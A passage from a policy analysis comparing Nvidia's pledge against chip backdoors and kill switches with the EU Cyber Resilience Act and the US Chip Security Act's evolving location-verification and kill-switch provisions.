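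These duties apply to products already on the market, including those whose support period has ended, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They therefore cover older accelerators that will never have to meet the design requirements. The deadline runs from when the maker is reasonably certain of the problem, after a prompt initial assessment.

The reporting duty would have applied to an event like the one at Juniper. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* lists an attacker's compromise of a maker's security-update channel as an example of a severe incident. But it notes that makers need not report a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited, so a backdoor that its builder had never used could also stay unreported. Even if a government had used one, the maker might dispute that this was exploitation by a "malicious actor", the Act's term.

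### How the Act classifies processors

All products covered by the Act must meet the same basic requirements, but some need stricter proof of compliance. Most makers can assess their own products and declare that they comply. Makers of Class I "important" products, which include microprocessors, microcontrollers and application-specific chips with security functions, can still do so if they fully follow recognised standards. Class II "important" products, which include tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers, need an independent assessment. A third category, "critical" products, includes smartcards and hardware security boxes.

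*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes these categories in more detail. It classifies a product by its core function, so a chip does not become a security product just because it contains a security component. A Class I microprocessor must carry out "central processing functions" and provide security functions, such as encryption or secure key storage, that aim to protect other products or services as well as the chip itself. An application-specific chip is custom-designed for a particular function and must meet the same security condition.

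The descriptions of these chip categories don't mention GPUs. Nvidia could argue that a GPU does not do central processing, because another processor in the server does that, and that a chip that can run many kinds of program is not application-specific. A regulator could reply that an H100 is custom-designed for parallel arithmetic, and that its attestation helps secure the cloud service around it. The argument for Class I is stronger for accelerators that cloud companies design only for AI, if someone sells them in the EU. Class II seems a poor fit for both GPUs and AI-only accelerators, because they are mainly for calculation rather than resisting physical attack. CENELEC's draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) describes Class II chips as security foundations for other products.

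Data-centre accelerators are therefore covered, but it is uncertain whether their makers will need outside assessment. Even an independent assessor would mainly examine design documents and test samples. The procedure does not require a search of the source code like the one Britain's centre carried out on Huawei's products.

### What the pledge and the Act each oblige a maker to do

Many makers will assess themselves under the Act, so buyers will still need to trust them. But national authorities can demand the technical documentation, buy products under a cover identity to test them, and order a maker to withdraw or recall a product. A maker that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, whereas Nvidia cannot be fined for declining to answer a customer's questions about Reber's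 post.

For breaches of the security and reporting requirements, the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $200 billion in annual sales, less than Nvidia's, could face a fine of up to $5 billion. Each EU country sets its own penalties within these limits. The amount will depend on the gravity and duration of the breach and on what the company did to correct it, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

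| Matter | Nvidia's pledge of August 2025 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden access built on purpose | Denies it exists | Requires protection from unauthorised access |
| Accidental flaws | Makes no promise | Requires makers to fix them, normally for at least five years |
| Remote shutdown | Denies it exists | Does not name it, but requires protection of basic functions |
| Collecting users' data | Denies spyware, and allows software that users agree to | Limits data to what the intended purpose needs |
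| Later firmware | Unclear | Covers it during the support period |
| Proof | Offers none | Requires technical documentation that authorities can demand |
| Geographical reach | Worldwide | Products sold in the EU |

Reber's denial and the Act differ most on unintended flaws. If an accelerator had a flaw like Spectre, the denial would still be true, but the Act would require the maker to fix the flaw and, if attackers were using it, to report it. This is probably the more valuable protection for most customers, because ordinary flaws are much more common than known cases of makers planting backdoors.

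The pledge is broader than the Act in that Reber rejects kill switches outright, whereas the Act leaves room for a disclosed one. A maker could document a licence lock, obtain the buyer's agreement and argue that a shutdown under the licence was authorised. Authorities could still intervene, because the Act lets them do so when a product meets its requirements but poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to essential services or another public interest. They may also consider "non-technical risk factors", which could presumably include a foreign government's power over the supplier. European regulators could therefore raise the same worry about American chips that China's regulator raised in 2025.

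## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, to require some means of showing that exported AI accelerators have not been smuggled. This would help the American government check on chip makers' customers, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires chip makers to protect their customers from intruders. The bill's sponsors have rewritten it more than once since May 2025, and supporters and opponents still argue about provisions that are no longer in it.

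### Progress through Congress

Senator Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. In his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, he argued that better security would let the United States keep expanding foreign access to its technology. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Foster.

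The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that advanced chips would not reach the Chinese military.

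In June Huizenga tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, but he seems not to have succeeded at that stage. The list of floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* shows him sponsoring a different amendment, on sharing missile technology with Britain and Australia. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. The chip measure probably entered the package later, when leaders of the two chambers were negotiating a joint text.

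Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment.

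The three measures are not yet law, although negotiators have approved them. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and the three measures had survived the stage at which the White House usually asks for changes. As of 3 December the negotiators had not released the joint text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources expected the text within days and said the bills had undergone "minimal changes". Until it is released, Huizenga's June amendment is the best guide to the wording.

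### The bill as introduced

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), identifies the chips it covers by their export-control classification numbers, the codes BIS uses to decide which goods need a licence. It lists the codes for high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them, plus any successor or substantially similar code. The bill covers more than data-centre chips, because BIS has controlled Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, since 2023.

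The bill would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require that every covered product be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. It defined a chip security mechanism loosely, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. Commerce could choose any technique for verifying location that was feasible when the law took effect. The House text, in the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), set the same deadline in the same words.

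Licence holders would also have had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip:

- was somewhere other than the location in the licence application;
- had gone to a different user;
- had undergone tampering, including attempts to fool the location check.

Even moving a chip between two sites in Singapore would trigger this duty, but a seller who never heard what happened to a chip had nothing to report.

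Commerce and the Defense Department would then have had a year to study further mechanisms. Their study was to include "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. A remote off switch is the most obvious example of the latter, and nothing in the bill excluded it. If the Commerce Secretary judged any mechanism appropriate, he would have had to require it on exported chips within two years of completing the study.

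The bill before Congress when Reber published the August 2025 post could have led to a compulsory kill switch within about three years, so the post seems more relevant than it would if the bill concerned only location checks. That outcome was far from certain, because the study also had to weigh each method's cost and the new vulnerabilities it might introduce, and Commerce could have rejected the idea. But a company that opposed kill switches still had good reason to object.

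### How the text changed

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft of 15 July 2025, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "be secured by", which no longer implies that the mechanism is on the chip. The draft still made location verification compulsory, but by the time the committee voted in March 2026, location verification was only one of several options.

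Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, quotes the main clauses of the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the full text that Huizenga offered on 28 June.

| Provision | As introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
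|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted | The same |
| Limit on the requirement | Feasible and appropriate techniques | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Feasible and appropriate techniques, consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
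| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| If Commerce thinks further mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

The June text defines a chip security mechanism by examples, any of which Commerce could accept:

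- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be;
- periodic attestations, by an American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which a trusted server times the chip's reply;
- other mechanisms that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

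An attestation here is a company's formal statement, not a chip's remote attestation. To use this option, an American company would have to show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with its own data centres abroad could probably show this, and might then never need to change its chips. Commerce may vary the requirement by region and company, so it could accept an attestation from that company but require timed checks from a new cloud provider in Malaysia.

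Supporters tend to describe the bill as stricter than it is. According to Eastland, Senator Warren told reporters that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to, but a chip under periodic audit would carry no tag. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote. Its *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the bill as requiring manufacturers to implement technical measures to "detect and prevent" smuggling. The June text doesn't necessarily require a technical measure, and its mechanisms are meant to detect smuggling, not prevent it.

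Rehman criticises the audit option because "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Advance notice could give smugglers time to deceive inspectors, as those in the Super Micro case allegedly did by setting out replica servers. However, the text does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits in its regulations, which would be a more natural place for that detail than a statute.

The change to the reporting duty is harder to judge. Under the original bill, a company had to report when it learned of a problem. Under the later versions, it must report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A chip that stopped responding would therefore eventually trigger a report, which a location check alone would not ensure. However, under the June text, Commerce "may" include this duty in its rule but does not have to.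 Without it, BIS might not be told when a chip in the verification scheme stopped responding, even if the scheme covered thousands of chips.

Huizenga's amendment also covers fewer products. It applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, which would exclude gaming cards, and it leaves out ordinary processors and the chips that route traffic in network switches. It does not apply to chips inside the United States or bind companies, such as TSMC, that only manufacture chips to another company's design.

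The amendment does not clearly identify who must comply. Commerce must ask for public comment on which categories of people the rules should cover. The duty could fall on Nvidia, the server builder that exports the machine, the data centre that runs it, or some combination of them.

### Deadlines, powers and penalties

If the President signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to start its first assessment immediately. By late July 2027, it would send Congress a report naming the mechanisms it planned to propose. Proposed regulations would follow by late September, and the final rule and the requirement would follow by the end of December.

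The requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in Commerce's own report, so the law's strictness would largely depend on that report. If Commerce recommended only audits for most countries, companies there could comply without new software. If it recommended timed checks for Southeast Asia, neoclouds there would need them. Reber's objections would matter much more to those neoclouds than to the audited companies.

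Further mechanisms would take longer. Commerce would have two years to finish the first study, annual studies would follow for three more years, and Commerce would have two years to act on each study. It could therefore impose a new mechanism as late as the end of 2033. Rehman calculates a worst case of about four years after enactment, but that counts only the first study.

The amendment would let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The original bill required only licence holders to supply information for this record. The June text extends the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. Nvidia could therefore have to hand over what it knows about a customer's chips even if a server builder exported them. Rehman regrets that the record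 is optional, since it would help verify a future AI treaty. Customers in places such as Jakarta or Riyadh might well object to Commerce keeping one.

A violation of the Chip Security Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department can also bar an offender from exporting. Wilful violations carry a maximum criminal penalty of a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

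Commerce could waive the requirements only if it made three findings: that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the rules, such as Huawei's Ascend processors. A complaint from Nvidia about lost sales would therefore not be enough. Commerce would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days before granting a waiver.

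### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

The June text ends its requirements with rules of construction, which are instructions on how to read the rest of a law. They begin by listing six things that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" do. One is requiring mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Another is mandating a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

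CAIS Action Fund relies on this clause to assert that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the wording doesn't support that. An explicit ban would bar the Commerce Secretary from requiring a kill switch, or bar exported chips from containing one. Under this clause, Nvidia could voluntarily build a kill switch without breaking the law. The clause does not mention backdoors or spyware, although a backdoor would presumably undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

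The clause does have some effect on the first set of mechanisms, which Commerce "shall" require, because it stops anyone from arguing that this duty includes installing an off switch. That argument would be weak anyway, since the mechanism must help verify whether a chip has been diverted, and an off switch doesn't do that. The clause matters more for geofencing, where such an argument would be stronger because a chip that stops working outside its territory has to establish where it is.

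The clause's effect on later mechanisms is doubtful. The phrase "nothing in this section" covers them, because they are in the same section, but Commerce "may" require them and does not have to. Read literally, the clause means that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require a kill switch, and Commerce could still decide to require one. The study of further mechanisms no longer covers methods of modifying a smuggled chip's functionality, but it does cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

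The item on kill switches is probably better read as a limit on Commerce's power than literally. The same opening words govern all six items, including one on applying the rules to chips inside the United States. Congress surely meant that item as a limit, not just as a statement that Commerce need not apply the rules there. If so, the item on kill switches should be a limit too. The sponsors' supporters have also said publicly that the bill forbids kill switches, which a judge might take into account.

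In practice, though, Commerce rather than a judge would usually decide what the clause means, because the June text extends to the new section the exemption from ordinary judicial review that most export-control decisions already have. A company challenging a kill-switch rule would need another route, such as a constitutional claim or an argument that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers.

The clause also governs only this section. Another item in the list preserves Commerce's existing powers, which BIS already uses to attach conditions to export licences. No one has tested whether BIS could use such a condition to require a kill switch. A later Congress could also pass a law requiring one, as Foster plans to propose. A sentence forbidding Commerce to require a remote shutdown under this or any other authority would settle most of these doubts. The lack of such a sentence doesn't show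 that anyone wants a kill switch, but it means the fund is promising chip buyers more than the bill does.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that the requirements are untested and perhaps infeasible. This is partly right about timed location checks, which nobody has tried at scale. CAIS Action Fund and GeoComply reply that the method can work. GeoComply stands to gain customers from a mandate, as do the shipment-tracking companies that supported the bill in a June 2026 letter. Those companies' products track boxes and pallets, so they provide useful evidence that a shipment arrived but weak evidence of where a chip is a year later.

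A better answer to the association is that the bill lets Commerce require only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, and Commerce may accept audits and inventories, which companies have used for decades. That makes the legal duty feasible almost by definition. But the duty might not catch many smugglers, because smugglers have allegedly already used deception to get past these more familiar methods.

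Nvidia, a member of the association, has also made the association's position harder to defend by requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Eastland, Nvidia promoted the software as a "new piece of technology" after Huang's hearing. Nvidia can hardly object that no such software is ready to use, though it can still argue that Fleet Intelligence has not been tested at global scale.

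*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit, argues that location verification could compromise the systems that the chips run, in allied countries as well as in the United States. This is Reber's argument about backdoors applied to a location check, and it's strongest against a mechanism that takes commands or has privileged access to the chip. The center describes a bill under which every advanced chip has a location check, which fits the original wording better than the June text.

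Supporters can point to two changes that answer it. Commerce must consult experts in hardware security and privacy, and the rules of construction address cybersecurity. But the June text requires an analysis of new vulnerabilities only in the later studies of further mechanisms. The initial assessment, which would choose the mechanisms that companies first install, has to cover costs, feasibility, effectiveness and American technology leadership. Commerce should look at vulnerabilities in that assessment too, and the consultation makes it likely that it will, but Congress could easily have made this compulsory.

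The remaining objection is that foreign buyers will lose trust in American chips. The H20 affair supports this objection, since China summoned Nvidia while the bill was still a proposal. But audits might not be more welcome than software, because some governments may dislike American inspectors in their data centres more than a signal that reveals a chip's rough position.

The bill's sponsors hope for the opposite effect. The original text said that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A buyer in the Gulf who has waited months for a licence might accept a location check to get one sooner. But the June text only requires Commerce to tell Congress of any changes to the controls that it recommends, not to relax them. BIS's decision in November to require licences for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore suggests that buyers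 should not count on looser controls.

The act would require Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict data exports or protect privacy, and to be flexible where necessary. China restricts data exports, and the requirement for a security mechanism would apply to chips that Nvidia lawfully sold there, because it covers exports to any foreign country. A licensed H200 in Shenzhen would need some mechanism even if it was where BIS had allowed it to be. Commerce could set a lighter requirement for such chips, but Chinese regulators who feared tracking in 2025 would then have to trust an American agency to keep it light.

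### Nvidia's pledge beside the bill

| Question | Nvidia's pledge of August 2025 | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Nvidia | Congress sets the duty, and Commerce chooses the mechanisms |
| What is covered? | Backdoors, kill switches and spyware in any Nvidia chip, anywhere | Diversion of exported data-centre AI chips, whoever designed them |
| Who checks? | No outside party named | Commerce, with audits, company statements or timed checks |
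| What is the penalty? | None of its own; general law on deception and warranties may apply | Fines of up to twice the transaction's value, loss of export rights, and prison for wilful violations |
| Who can change it? | Nvidia, at any time | Commerce, by regulation or waiver; Congress, by passing a new law |

Nvidia could comply with the June text and still truthfully say that its chips have no kill switches, because none of the listed mechanisms disables a chip. It could also truthfully deny having backdoors if the check gave nobody access to the owner's data or programs. If Commerce accepted audits or company statements for a particular customer, that customer's chips would not have to change, and everything in Reber's post would be as true as before.

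The denial of spyware would be harder to maintain. If Commerce published the rule and Nvidia documented the software, that would meet the requirement that customers know about the check. But they would consent to it only as a legal condition of getting the chip, because the Act would bind AMD as well as Nvidia, leaving no lawful source of advanced American accelerators without some form of verification.

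Commerce's reports to Congress would have to be unclassified but could include a classified annex. The regulations would be public, so a secret legal duty to install something is unlikely. But a Chinese buyer who already distrusts the US government would wonder what is in the annex, and Nvidia might not be able to tell them.

Reber's exception for optional software would not cover a mandatory timed check, since Commerce's rule may require companies to report any attempt to disable, deceive or get round the mechanism. The check would not serve its purpose if owners could switch it off without consequences. Nvidia would have to defend such software as a disclosed legal requirement, which is a respectable defence but differs from Reber's.

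His "never will be" pledge would hold only as long as the Commerce Department did not require kill switches. The first study of further mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028. From then on, whether Nvidia could keep repeating its denial would depend partly on how the Commerce Secretary interpreted the word "direct".
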